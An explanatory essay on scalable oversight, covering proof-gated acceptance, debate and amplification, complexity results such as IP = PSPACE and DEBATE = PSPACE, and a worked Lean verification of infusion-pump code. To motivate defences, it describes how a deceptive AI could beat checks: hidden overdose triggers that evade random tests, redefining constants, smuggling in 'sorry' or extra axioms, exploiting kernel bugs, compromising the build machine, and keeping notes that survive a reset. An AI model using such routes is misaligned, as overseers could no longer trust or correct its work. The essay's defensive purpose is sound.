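# Formal verification, debate and amplification as ways to use untrusted AI

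## Using the work of an AI system you do not trust

Formal verification, debate and amplification are methods for deciding whether to accept work from an untrusted AI, meaning a system whose output may be wrong or deliberately misleading. Researchers call the wider field scalable oversight. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) describe its question as how a weak verifier can check what more powerful AI systems have computed. The decision is made by an overseer, which can be a person, a group of people, or a weaker AI system that people already trust. The overseer has to accept or reject a program, a diagnosis or a plan that it could not feasibly have produced itself.

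Using the work of an untrusted AI sometimes goes very well. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Nobody could have read it in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the Riemann hypothesis and not a similar but easier statement, and several independent proof checkers had accepted the argument. The verification required mathematical understanding only to make sure that Lean's definition of the Riemann hypothesis matches what mathematicians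 mean by it.

Most of what people want from AI does not come with a check like that.

### When checking is easier than doing

A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. The checker needs no skill at sudoku, only to confirm that no digit repeats in any row, column or box and that the printed clues are unchanged. Factoring is similar. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by trial division takes 23 attempts, one for each prime up to 83, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the multiplication is still trivial for a computer, but the search is so slow that people have built codes that rely on its difficulty. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) uses a general version of these puzzles, in which someone must set the variables in a logical formula to make it true. An AI that claims such a setting exists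 only has to provide it, and a human can test it.

The idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one has a long history. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces it to the psychology of memory, which separates recognising a thing from recalling it, and to theoretical computer science, where it became the question of whether every answer that is easy to check is also easy to find. But checking is not always easier for language models. The same paper cites Song and colleagues, who found no gap when they tested one model, Qwen-2, on a set of factual questions, and West and colleagues, who documented cases where models generate better than they check. Anyone who plans to have one AI check another should therefore not assume that a model able to write good answers can also recognise them.

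Suppose a hospital group asks an AI whether to merge two maternity wards and gets a forty-page strategy memo in favour. The memo has no equivalent of the sudoku's rows and columns to check. Its recommendation depends on forecasts of births and staffing, on what it leaves out, and on how to weigh money against travel time. Waiting to see what happens helps little, because results come slowly and the group will see the outcome of only one choice. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes some tasks of this kind, such as economic policy, as "beyond human scale". A single person can neither perform them nor take in enough to judge how well an AI performs them, and learning from results that take years to arrive is very slow.

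Judging the memo by how good it looks is a tempting but unreliable shortcut. In *Writeup*, their account of research at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare it to hiring a physicist and paying for answers according to how good they look to a layperson, which gives the physicist an incentive to be lazy and wrong.

*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper about AI in university mathematics, concludes that overseeing AI takes little competence where there is an easy check. Elsewhere, the overseer needs roughly the skill of someone who could have produced the answer, and in many cases more, since it is easier to avoid a believable mistake than to spot one. The paper supports this with argument, not measurement, and there are exceptions. For example, most people who can't make a soufflé can tell when one has collapsed. The paper also counts judging whether a step in a proof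 is valid among the tasks with no easy check. This seems right for a proof in ordinary prose, but it is false for the same proof written in Lean. The difficulty of checking work depends partly on its form, and an overseer may be able to insist on a different form.

### A pump with two requirements

Suppose a hospital has an AI rewrite the software of an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. The engineers who receive the code require that the dose never exceed a set limit and that the alarm messages be clear to a nurse under stress.

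The case is invented, but it resembles real ones. *Open PCA Pump Requirements*, written for a pump that patients can trigger themselves for pain relief, includes an exception case headed "Maximum Safe Dose". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has run a Generic Infusion Pump Project to develop safety models for such devices. According to RAPS, a body for regulatory professionals, the FDA has found problems with software and human factors in pumps from across the industry.

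Engineers can state A formally. Write D(t) for the total amount of drug that the pump has delivered by time t, and L for the most that it may deliver in any hour. Requirement A then becomes:

D(t) − D(t − 1 hour) ≤ L, for every time t and every possible sequence of button presses and sensor readings.

This method does not work as well for B. The engineers can formalise some requirements, such as that each message has at most ten words, names the drug and appears within a second. But a message can meet all of these and still confuse a nurse who is dealing with two other alarms at night. Whether a message is clear depends on how the nurse understands it, which nobody knows how to formalise.

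Computer scientists call the party that makes a claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. Here the AI is the prover, its claim is that the new code meets the requirements, and the hospital's checking procedure is the verifier. A checking procedure should be complete, meaning that it accepts any correct claim that is honestly presented, and sound, meaning that it rejects any false claim, whatever the prover does. Either property is useless alone, since a hospital could achieve perfect soundness by rejecting every program and perfect completeness by installing every one. Soundness may hold only with high probability. In the protocol that Guan and colleagues designed, a cheating prover gets a false result past the verifier at most one time in three. If the verifier runs the protocol ten times independently and rejects after any failure, that probability drops below one in 59,000.

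A specification is a formal statement of what the work must satisfy, like the inequality above, and it is easy to get wrong. The engineers meant "deliver the prescribed dose, and never more than L" but wrote down only the second half, so a pump whose motor never turns satisfies the inequality. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, gives a similar example in which two lines of Lean state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The statement resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error does little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement. The error in the pump's specification is worse, because the pump with the dead motor comes with a valid proof.

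Ground truth is whatever makes an answer right or wrong. For A it is how the code behaves. For B there are at least two candidates: the opinion of experienced nurses who read the messages, and what nurses actually do when the alarm goes off in a simulated emergency. These two can give different answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes a related difference in the theory, which is that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct, whereas that paper treats the human as a checker who may carry out a check badly. For the pump, if the verdict of a panel of nurses defines clarity, the panel makes no mistake when it approves a confusing message.

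### Mistakes, deception and what a passed check covers

The pump code might break the dose limit because the AI confused milligrams with micrograms on a rarely used menu, or because the AI put the fault there on purpose. Random testing is much more likely to catch an honest bug than a deliberately hidden one. If an honest bug shows up on one in a thousand randomly chosen inputs, five thousand random tests will catch it with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. But if the overdose happens only after someone keys in one particular ten-digit number, five thousand random ten-digit entries have about one chance in two million of hitting it. A dishonest author who knows how the tests work will choose a trigger like that, which is why the definition of soundness includes the words "whatever the prover does".

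How much deliberate deception to expect is a separate matter. According to the post on Xena, three of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 have since been retracted over a sign error, a mistake people also make. Breitner (2026), who wrote one of the checkers that the Lean community ran on the Riemann proof, describes in *Riemann con leche* a worry that AI agents might exploit a bug in Lean instead of writing the proof they were asked for. He has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked to. If a check is sound, the overseer can rely on it without first settling whether the AI intends to deceive.

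Even a correct answer may do harm. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Paul Christiano imagined an extreme case, a brilliant and hostile AI that can send out only messages that pass an automatic filter. He saw that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis could still contain a threat or a trick aimed at its readers. He proposed letting the filter report only whether the AI had succeeded, rewarding or punishing the AI each time, and piecing together the shortest proof from many such yes-or-no results. He later conceded that he could not prove the AI would respond to these incentives as planned, and then that the scheme does not work. The problem remains, because a proof that the pump code meets requirement A does not rule out that the same code sends patients' records to a stranger.

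Accepting one output also requires much less than certifying the system that made it. A hospital with a proof of A for this program knows nothing about the next program from the same AI. Watching the AI work would not be enough to certify it either. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that once an agent is more competent than its checker, even perfect observation does not reveal whether the agent is right. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) aims at guarantees for a whole system, and argues that tests alone cannot supply them. It points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of release. An overseer who only needs to accept individual outputs can use good work from a bad system, provided that each piece passes a check that the system cannot cheat.

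### Three proposals

Under proof-gated acceptance, an overseer uses a piece of work only if a proof checker confirms that it meets a stated specification. The idea goes back to Necula and Lee (1996), who introduced proof-carrying code in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. An operating system publishes a safety policy, an untrusted supplier attaches a formal proof that its program obeys the policy, and the system checks the proof before running the program. In their trials on small programs that filter network traffic, the check took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose the same rule for advanced AI in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that a proof can be checked whatever the aims of the AI that wrote it.

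Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue for competing answers and look for holes in each other's case, and a weaker judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a contest. Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. For requirement B, one AI could defend an alarm message while the other describes how a tired nurse would misread it. Guan and colleagues are uneasy about a different assumption, that one of the two debaters is truthful. Their own protocol involves questioning a single AI system, with no opponent.

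Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed amplification later in 2018. A person with a hard question breaks it into easier ones, gives them to copies of an AI model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to imitate the combined result, which makes its copies more useful in the next round. For requirement B, the easier questions might be what else a given word could mean on a ward, or which two messages look alike at a glance. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how the person chooses the questions and combines the answers, and there is no external score.

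### What to ask of any method

Anyone considering one of these methods should ask what it requires them to trust. The Riemann proof required trust in a definition, some proof checkers and the computers they ran on. Debate requires trust in, among other things, the judge's ability to resist a persuasive debater.

They should also ask what the method uses to decide what is true, such as a formal statement, a measured outcome or a person's verdict. If it uses a person's verdict, they need to know whether it allows for that verdict being mistaken.

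The tasks also differ in what a person has to do and how often. Guan and colleagues give the example of an AI that reads hundreds of pages of company records and lists the laws that the company has broken. An expert could check the list by reading everything, but that is far too much work for one training example. The inequality for the pump is hard to get right, but the engineers write it only once.

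A program that fails the check may be dangerous, or it may be fine but lack a proof that anyone could find. Having the AI try again is safe only if the check is perfectly sound. If a check lets a bad program through one time in a hundred, and the AI submits a hundred bad programs on which the check errs independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

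## What a limited checker can verify, in complexity theory

Complexity theorists classify problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Since the 1980s they have also studied a version of the overseer's problem, asking what a weak verifier can verify with help from a strong prover that it does not trust. Proof checking and debate are two ways to use such help.

A "weak" verifier is one that must finish in polynomial time. For an input of length n, it may take n², n³ or another fixed power of n steps, but not 2ⁿ. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a prover's help. The prover has no time limit. This assumption is cautious if the AI is dishonest, but generous if it is honest, because an honest AI has to find the proofs it presents.

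### Proofs that the verifier only reads

In the simplest arrangement, the prover hands over a written proof and the verifier checks it line by line. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a verifier can check in polynomial time. The blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes a Meta employee whose boss wants 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group, but anyone given a list of 300 names can check it by looking up all 44,850 pairs. Machine-checked proofs, such as those written in Lean, work the same way.

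If P and NP were equal, the verifier could find the 300 friends without the prover. Whether they are equal was still an open question in December 2026. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts the probability that they differ at 96%.

Written proofs work less well when the answer is "no". Suppose the employee reports that no such group exists. The obvious proof goes through every set of 300 users and names two in each who are not friends, which would be far too long to read. Requirement A for the infusion pump, that no sequence of button presses leads to an overdose, has the same form. Sometimes a clever argument covers all the cases at once and makes the proof short, but nobody knows how to guarantee that such an argument exists.

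### Questions and coin tosses

In the mid-1980s Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff let the verifier ask questions and toss coins that the prover had not seen, but the verifier had to tolerate a small chance of error.

In an example from *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992), a prover claims that two networks differ in structure, so that no relabelling of the nodes turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one network by tossing a coin, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which network it started from. A powerful prover can always tell if the networks differ, but if they have the same structure, the shuffled copy could have come from either, and a lying prover guesses correctly only half the time. Its chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million. For networks with 50 nodes, 20 shuffles therefore give the verifier strong evidence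 that none of the roughly 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible relabellings turns one network into the other.

IP, for "interactive proof", is the class of problems that a verifier can settle by questioning a prover. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim with probability above 2/3, and soundness means that it accepts a false one with probability below 1/3. Repeating the protocol and taking the majority result makes both kinds of error rarer.

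### The sum-check protocol

Sum-check is a protocol for confirming the total of a polynomial over all inputs made of zeros and ones. It can be applied to logical formulas because they can be turned into polynomials. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). On inputs of 0 and 1, the polynomial equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so its total is the number of settings that make the formula true. If the formula is true exactly when its variables describe a group of 300 friends, a total of zero proves that no such group exists.

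Let g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3, and do all arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The four values are g(0,0) = 3, g(0,1) = 3, g(1,0) = 4 and g(1,1) = 6, so the true total is 16. An honest run goes as follows.

1. The prover claims a total of 16 and sends the expression 4x + 6, which is g(x,0) + g(x,1).
2. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1 and checks that 6 + 10 = 16. It then picks a random value, say x = 5, at which the expression gives 26.
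3. The prover must now justify the claim that g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 26. It sends 10y + 8, which is g(5, y).
4. The verifier checks that 8 + 18 = 26 and picks another random value, say y = 7, at which the expression gives 78.
5. The verifier computes g(5,7) itself. The result is 70 + 5 + 3 = 78, and it accepts.

Each round replaces a claim about a sum with a claim about a sum half as long, until only one value is left, which the verifier can compute alone.

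Now suppose the prover claims a total of 20. It can't send 4x + 6, because 6 + 10 is not 20. It has to send a false expression that passes the check, such as 6x + 7, where 7 + 13 = 20. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, even modulo a prime. These two meet at x = 50, where both equal 4. If the verifier picks 50, the prover can answer honestly from then on and the verifier will accept the false total. But if the verifier picks 5, the false expression gives 37 where the true one gives 26, and the prover has to lie again. It might send 11y + 13, since 13 + 24 = 37. This line meets the true line, 10y + 8, only at y = 96. The verifier picks 7, where the false line gives 90, and rejects because g(5,7) = 78.

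The prover therefore has two chances to get lucky, each with probability at most 1/101, so a false total survives with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. MIT's course notes *SumCheck* (2026) prove the general bound. A cheating prover succeeds with probability at most md/p when there are m variables, none is raised to a power higher than d, and the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p.

With only two variables, it is easier to add the four numbers directly than to run the protocol. With 100 variables the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds and one evaluation of g. It also needs a larger prime. Modulo 101, the bound on the probability of accepting a false sum would be 100/101 at best, which is useless, and a true count of 117 would be indistinguishable from 16. With a 128-bit prime the bound is below 10⁻³⁵, even if variables appear to the third power.

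### One prover reaches PSPACE

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues give the example of perfect play in the board game Go with a limit on the number of turns. A computer can try every possible game one after another and store only the current one, so it would not run out of memory even though the search would take longer than the age of the universe.

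According to *Lecture Notes 22*, a university handout on interactive proofs, Nisan announced on November 27, 1989 that several provers together could convince a verifier of the answers to counting problems, such as how many settings make a formula true. On December 13, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed that one prover was enough. On December 26, Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, which means that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those a computer can solve using a polynomial amount of memory. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that, as of November 2026, it was still unknown whether a computer alone can solve the counting problems in polynomial time.

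Shamir had to handle claims that alternate, such as "Black has a move such that, for every reply by White, Black has a move...". Each "for every" becomes a product in the polynomial and can double its highest power, so the prover's messages soon become too long for the verifier to read. Shamir found a way to keep the powers low. The other half of the theorem, that IP contains nothing beyond PSPACE, is easier to prove. A computer with polynomial memory can explore the tree of all possible conversations between prover and verifier and work out the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier.

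In principle, an AI could convince a person with a laptop that Black wins from a given position in Go. If Black did not win, any AI would have only a tiny probability of convincing them. The person would not need a second AI or have to trust the first. But Shamir's prover may need time that grows exponentially with the memory the computation uses.

If every task looked like Go, there would be little reason to study debate.

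### A question that no nurse can answer

At the end of the sum-check, the verifier computes g(5,7), which it can do because it has the formula for g. The verifier has no formula for requirement B, that the pump's alarm messages be clear to a nurse under stress.

Suppose the engineers are deciding whether to include each of two details in a message. Let x be 1 if the message names the drug and 0 if it does not, and let y be 1 if it gives the time remaining. A nurse reads the four versions and marks each as clear (1) or unclear (0). An AI claims that three of the four are clear. To run the sum-check on this claim, the verifier would need the nurse's verdict on a message with values such as x = 5 and y = 7. No such message exists, because a message either names the drug or doesn't.

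The verifier could instead construct a polynomial that agrees with the nurse on the four real messages. If her verdict is a on the message with neither feature, b on the one with only the drug's name, c on the one with only the time, and d on the one with both, the simplest such polynomial has the value 24a − 30b − 28c + 35d at x = 5, y = 7. This value depends on all four verdicts, so the verifier has to ask all four questions to compute it. With 100 options it would have to ask 2¹⁰⁰ questions, which is the work the sum-check was supposed to avoid.

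Theorists represent the nurse by an oracle, which anyone can question but nobody can look inside. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the computation stands for a plan written in ordinary language, and each query to the oracle stands for a question to a person. An oracle can also represent an experiment. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives a physician's judgment of medical records and a laboratory test of a molecule as examples of oracles.

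A result relativises if it remains true when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Shamir's proof does not relativise, for the reason given in the nurse example, and Chang and colleagues showed that no other proof of IP = PSPACE can either. They considered a random oracle, whose answer to each question is fixed in advance by a fair coin toss. The problem is to decide whether the oracle answers "yes" to an odd or even number of n-bit questions. A computer with little memory can solve it by asking every n-bit question and keeping track of whether the number of "yes" answers so far is odd.

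A single prover cannot convince a fast verifier whether the number of yes answers an oracle gives is odd or even. Suppose n = 20, so there are 1,048,576 questions, and the verifier has time to ask 1,000 of them. Suppose also that the count is odd, and that an honest prover convinces the verifier of this with probability above 2/3. Some question must have less than a 0.1% chance of being among the 1,000. If the oracle's answer to that question is changed, the count becomes even, but a lying prover can send the same messages the honest one sent. The verifier will notice only if it asks the changed question, so it still accepts with probability above 66%, when it should accept with probability below 1/3. Chang and colleagues used this argument to prove that IP does not contain all of PSPACE for almost every random oracle.

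More recent work makes the gap look wider. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that Bouland and colleagues found an oracle relative to which a single prover cannot even establish everything a quantum computer can compute quickly.

Complexity theorists used to see relativisation mainly as an obstacle. In 1975 Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed one oracle relative to which P and NP are equal and another relative to which they differ, so no argument that relativises can settle whether P equals NP. Shamir's theorem impressed the field partly because its proof overcame this kind of obstacle by using the inner structure of the computation. A person's judgment provides no such structure to use.

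### Why debate reaches PSPACE, with or without an oracle

In Irving and colleagues' theoretical model of debate, a polynomial-time judge decides between two debaters. If both debaters play perfectly, these debates settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, a theorem written as DEBATE = PSPACE.

The proof uses quantified formulas, logical formulas in which "there is" and "for every" alternate. Any such formula is a game in which Alice sets the "there is" variables and Bob sets the "for every" variables, in the order the variables appear. Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true. For example, suppose x and y can each be 0 or 1. "There is an x such that, for every y, x equals y" is false, because whatever x Alice chooses, Bob can choose the other value for y. "For every y there is an x such that x equals y" is true, because Bob has to choose first and Alice can match him. The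 judge only has to substitute the values they chose and check whether the part without quantifiers is true.

Every problem in PSPACE can be written as a formula of this kind. Suppose the claim is that a computer with polynomial memory gets from state S to state T in 2ᵏ steps. This is true exactly when there is a midway state M such that, for both halves of the computation, S to M and M to T, the computer finishes in 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps. Each halving adds one "there is" and one "for every". After k halvings, the claim is about a single step, which the judge can check. Conversely, a computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins a debate by trying every possible exchange, one at a time, as it can with Go, so debate can't decide any problem outside PSPACE.

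Irving and colleagues rank debates by the number of statements the judge hears. With no statements, the judge decides alone, and the class of questions it can decide is P. One statement by Alice gives NP, and a written proof is a debate of this kind, since Bob never replies. Each further statement gives a class at least as large, and letting the number of statements grow with the length of the question gives PSPACE.

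In another example, Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks for her counts up to 500 and from 501 to 1,000, which must add up to 169. The true counts are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that range in two and gives a count for each half, and they continue in the same way. After at most ten halvings, she is making a false claim about a single number. If she claims that 871 is prime, for example, the judge can find that 871 = 13 × 67. The judge only has to do a few additions and test one number.

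The proof of DEBATE = PSPACE relativises because the judge uses only ordinary inputs. If the formula includes questions to an oracle, the debaters still choose only zeros and ones, so the judge asks questions that the oracle can answer, which in the alarm example are questions about real messages. A single prover fails on the odd-or-even problem, but two debaters can settle it easily. Alice says whether the count is odd or even in each half of the 1,048,576 questions, Bob points to a half where she is wrong, and after 20 halvings the judge asks the oracle one question.

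Replacing Bob with a coin shows what he contributes. Chang and colleagues describe such a protocol with one prover. The verifier asks for the midway state of a long computation, tosses a coin to choose a half, and repeats until one step is left. This protocol does relativise. But if only one step of the prover's account is false, the verifier catches the lie only when the coin chooses the faulty half every time. For a computation of about a million steps, that takes 20 lucky tosses in a row. The verifier would need about a million attempts to have a good chance of catching the lie, so the protocol saves it no work compared with running the computation itself. Bob catches the lie at the first attempt because he knows which half is wrong.

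The theorem therefore requires trust in how the debaters play, rather than trust in an answer. Chiesa and colleagues note that a single prover cannot make efficient checking possible for arbitrary computations that consult an oracle, and that debate avoids this limit by assuming that one prover is honest. An honest Bob must also be able to find the faulty half, because otherwise he does no better than the coin. Irving and colleagues say that the results in complexity theory are only analogies, and that they do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

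Later work changes the game. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) limits both debaters' computing power, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) tries to reduce the number of questions the judge asks a person.

### Two provers on the same side, and cross-examination

Before anyone proposed debate for AI, theorists had tried adding a second prover who cooperates with the first. The two can agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the questions start. MIP is the class of problems that a verifier can settle this way. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that MIP equals NEXP, the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long. NEXP contains all of PSPACE.

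A map with 2¹⁰⁰ countries is too large to draw, but a short program can compute which countries are neighbours. Two provers claim that the map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. The verifier can pick two neighbouring countries and ask each prover for the colour of one of them. Sometimes it asks both provers about the same country, to check that they are using the same colouring. Since neither prover knows what the other has been asked, they have to agree on a colouring in advance.

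A bad colouring might go wrong at only one border, which random questions would almost never hit. The proof that MIP = NEXP solves this by encoding the whole colouring as a polynomial, which spreads an error over so many points that random questions are likely to find it. But then the verifier again needs values at points outside the zeros and ones. As expected, Chang and colleagues found that MIP falls short of NEXP for almost every random oracle. A second cooperating prover can still help when there is an oracle. Fortnow reports that the work by Bouland and colleagues, together with another recent paper, gives the first oracle relative to which MIP and IP differ, answering a question from his 1989 doctoral thesis.

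A single AI can serve as both provers if the verifier can reset it to an earlier state. Guan and colleagues prove that such a verifier can settle the same problems as one who questions several provers kept apart. An AI restored from a saved copy does not remember what the verifier asked it after the copy was made, unless it stored notes somewhere the reset does not reach.

Debate can also reach NEXP if each debater can cross-examine several copies of the opponent that cannot communicate with each other. Barnes and colleagues introduced this rule because dishonest debaters in their experiments kept changing what they claimed to have meant. In the map example, Alice claims to have a valid colouring, and Bob asks different copies of her for the colours of countries. No copy knows what he has asked the others, so her answers commit her to a single colouring. If two copies contradict each other,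 Bob shows the judge the contradiction. If no valid colouring exists, hers must give two neighbours the same colour somewhere, and Bob, who has unlimited computing power, can find that pair and show it to the judge. The argument needs no polynomial, because Bob searches for the error instead of relying on chance to find it. It therefore relativises, and would work even if the program that decides which countries are neighbours had to consult a person.

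| Who the verifier hears from | Problems settled without an oracle | Problems settled when everyone shares a random oracle |
|---|---|---|
| One prover, under questioning | PSPACE | Less than PSPACE |
| Two cooperating provers who cannot communicate | NEXP | Less than NEXP |
| Two competing provers | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Two competing provers with cross-examination | NEXP | NEXP |

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, drops the counterarguments used in earlier versions of debate. The UK's AI Security Institute lists an open problem of bringing back counterarguments and cross-examination without losing the newer protocol's advantages. It also asks whether techniques from multi-prover proofs could help.

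### Does only relativising theory matter for AI safety?

According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the institute's alignment team has concluded from these results that any theorem about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The reasoning is that the verifier in AI safety is usually a person. An overseer can ask a person questions, but cannot write the person down as a formula and evaluate it at x = 5.

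The team calls this rule a heuristic and has not defined exactly what a "non-relativising result" is. Someone may find an application that breaks the rule, and the team would welcome that, since methods that do not relativise are often more powerful. The team also restricts the rule to messy settings where the verifier is something like a human. Other techniques can work when a stronger verifier is available. The engineers have a formula for requirement A on the pump, so the rule gives them no reason to avoid methods that exploit the formula.

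Another reason not to treat the rule as a law is that a nurse's judgments have patterns, while a random oracle's answer to one question gives no information about its answer to the next. If a nurse finds one message confusing, she will probably find a slightly longer version confusing too. The impossibility results leave room for protocols that exploit such patterns, as long as someone can say what the patterns are. Guan and colleagues mention an extreme case, in which the verifier can also consult a polynomial that extends the oracle's answers beyond zeros and ones. The theorems IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP then hold again, but no such polynomial is available for a nurse's judgments. Chen and colleagues assume, more realistically, that a few wrong answers from the oracle would not change the conclusion, and they use this assumption to construct relativising protocols that need only one prover.

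Even where the rule applies, passing it is not enough, because an oracle that everyone shares can represent human intuition and its limits but not the limits of the machines. In the proof of DEBATE = PSPACE, Bob always knows which half of Alice's claim is false. A real AI might be fairly sure that an alarm message will confuse nurses but unable to say which part of the argument for the message is wrong. The UK team says that modelling this takes a second oracle.

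## Accepting only work that comes with a machine-checked proof

The engineers have a formula for requirement A, the pump's dose limit, so they can refuse any program that comes without a machine-checked proof, which they can't do for the alarm messages.

The proof has to be formal. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in principle do this by hand, but there are so many steps that people leave it to software. The part of Lean that checks proofs is called the kernel. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Lorica (2026) in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* that Lean is a big piece of code, but that anyone who relies on a result proved in it needs to trust only the kernel.

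Tegmark and Omohundro rely on this separation when they argue that a proof can be checked whatever the aims of the AI that wrote it. A hostile AI far more capable than any human may find proofs that no human could, but it can't find a valid proof of a false statement, because none exists. People could therefore let a system they neither understand nor trust write a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, check the proof with a much simpler program that they do trust, and then run the AI's program. A more capable AI could meet more demanding specifications but would be no better at faking a proof. The argument is sound, but it covers only the exact statement that the AI proved, and it assumes that the checker works.

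### Seven steps for the pump

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or try to mislead the reader. It treats any AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed as malicious. It recommends checking such proofs with *Comparator*, a tool from Lean's developers that compares a statement the overseer wrote with the statement the AI proved. A hospital that followed this advice for the pump would go through seven steps, nearly all of which would still require it to trust something.

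The engineers start by writing the specification, and the hospital trusts them to know what the pump is for. The inequality D(t) − D(t − 1 hour) ≤ L limits the total dose delivered in the past hour, but a pump whose motor never turns would satisfy it. The engineers therefore also require the pump to deliver each prescribed dose within ten seconds of its falling due, unless it would take the past hour's total above L.

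Next, someone who did not write the specification audits it. One way is to invent programs that ought to fail and check that the specification excludes them. The dead motor now fails, but a pump that gives every patient L each hour, even without a prescription, still passes. The engineers therefore need a third condition, that the pump delivers only prescribed doses. Lean can't help with this step because it can check that a statement has been proved, but not that the statement is the one the engineers meant. The hospital is relying on the auditors to think of the possible failures, since they can't test for any others. They should finish before the AI starts, so that nobody is tempted to adjust the specification to fit the AI's work.

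The AI then writes the program and the proof. Suppose its program keeps a log of every dose. When a prescribed dose d falls due, the program adds up the doses from the past hour, calls the total S, and delivers d only if S + d ≤ L. The proof that the hourly total never exceeds L has three parts:

1. At the start the log is empty, so the total is 0.
2. When the pump delivers a dose, the program has just checked that the new total is at most L.
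3. Between doses the total can only fall, as old doses drop out of the past hour.

These three cases cover every possible sequence of button presses, including the one ten-digit entry that five thousand random tests would almost certainly miss, so the hospital does not have to trust anyone at this step.

The fourth step is to run the checker in isolation. Building a Lean proof runs code supplied by the proof's author, which can do anything other programs can. The Lean Language Reference warns that a determined attacker can compromise the computer this way, after which no further check on that computer can be trusted. *Comparator* therefore uses two files. The engineers write the theorem in one and leave the proof blank, and the AI writes the same theorem in the other with a proof. The tool builds the AI's file in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and exports the result as data.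 Outside the sandbox, it confirms that every definition used in the theorem is the same in both files. Without that comparison, the AI could define L as a thousand times the real limit and prove a true theorem about the wrong number. The hospital still has to trust the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware. It also has to make sure that nobody has already built the AI's file on the same machine, since that could have altered the engineers' file.

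*Comparator* next checks for gaps and extra axioms. Someone writing a Lean proof can put the word "sorry" in place of a missing part, which Lean then treats as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. An author can also declare new axioms openly. With the axiom "the total never exceeds L", the proof for the pump would take one line. Lean's editor normally marks success with a pair of blue check marks, but these still appear when a theorem depends on an earlier one that has a gap. *Comparator* lists every axiom behind the theorem and rejects the proof if any is missing from the engineers' list of permitted ones, normally the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. The hospital is trusting that this logic is consistent. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Werner that offers some reassurance by translating a logic close to Lean's into ordinary set theory, with extra assumptions about very large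 infinite sets.

The sixth step is to recheck the proof with an independent kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels and that one command runs a proof through all of them. The hospital then only has to trust that no single bug affects every kernel. It does need current versions, because *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a false "disproof" of a famous conjecture that got past both the official kernel and an outdated second one by using a different bug in each.

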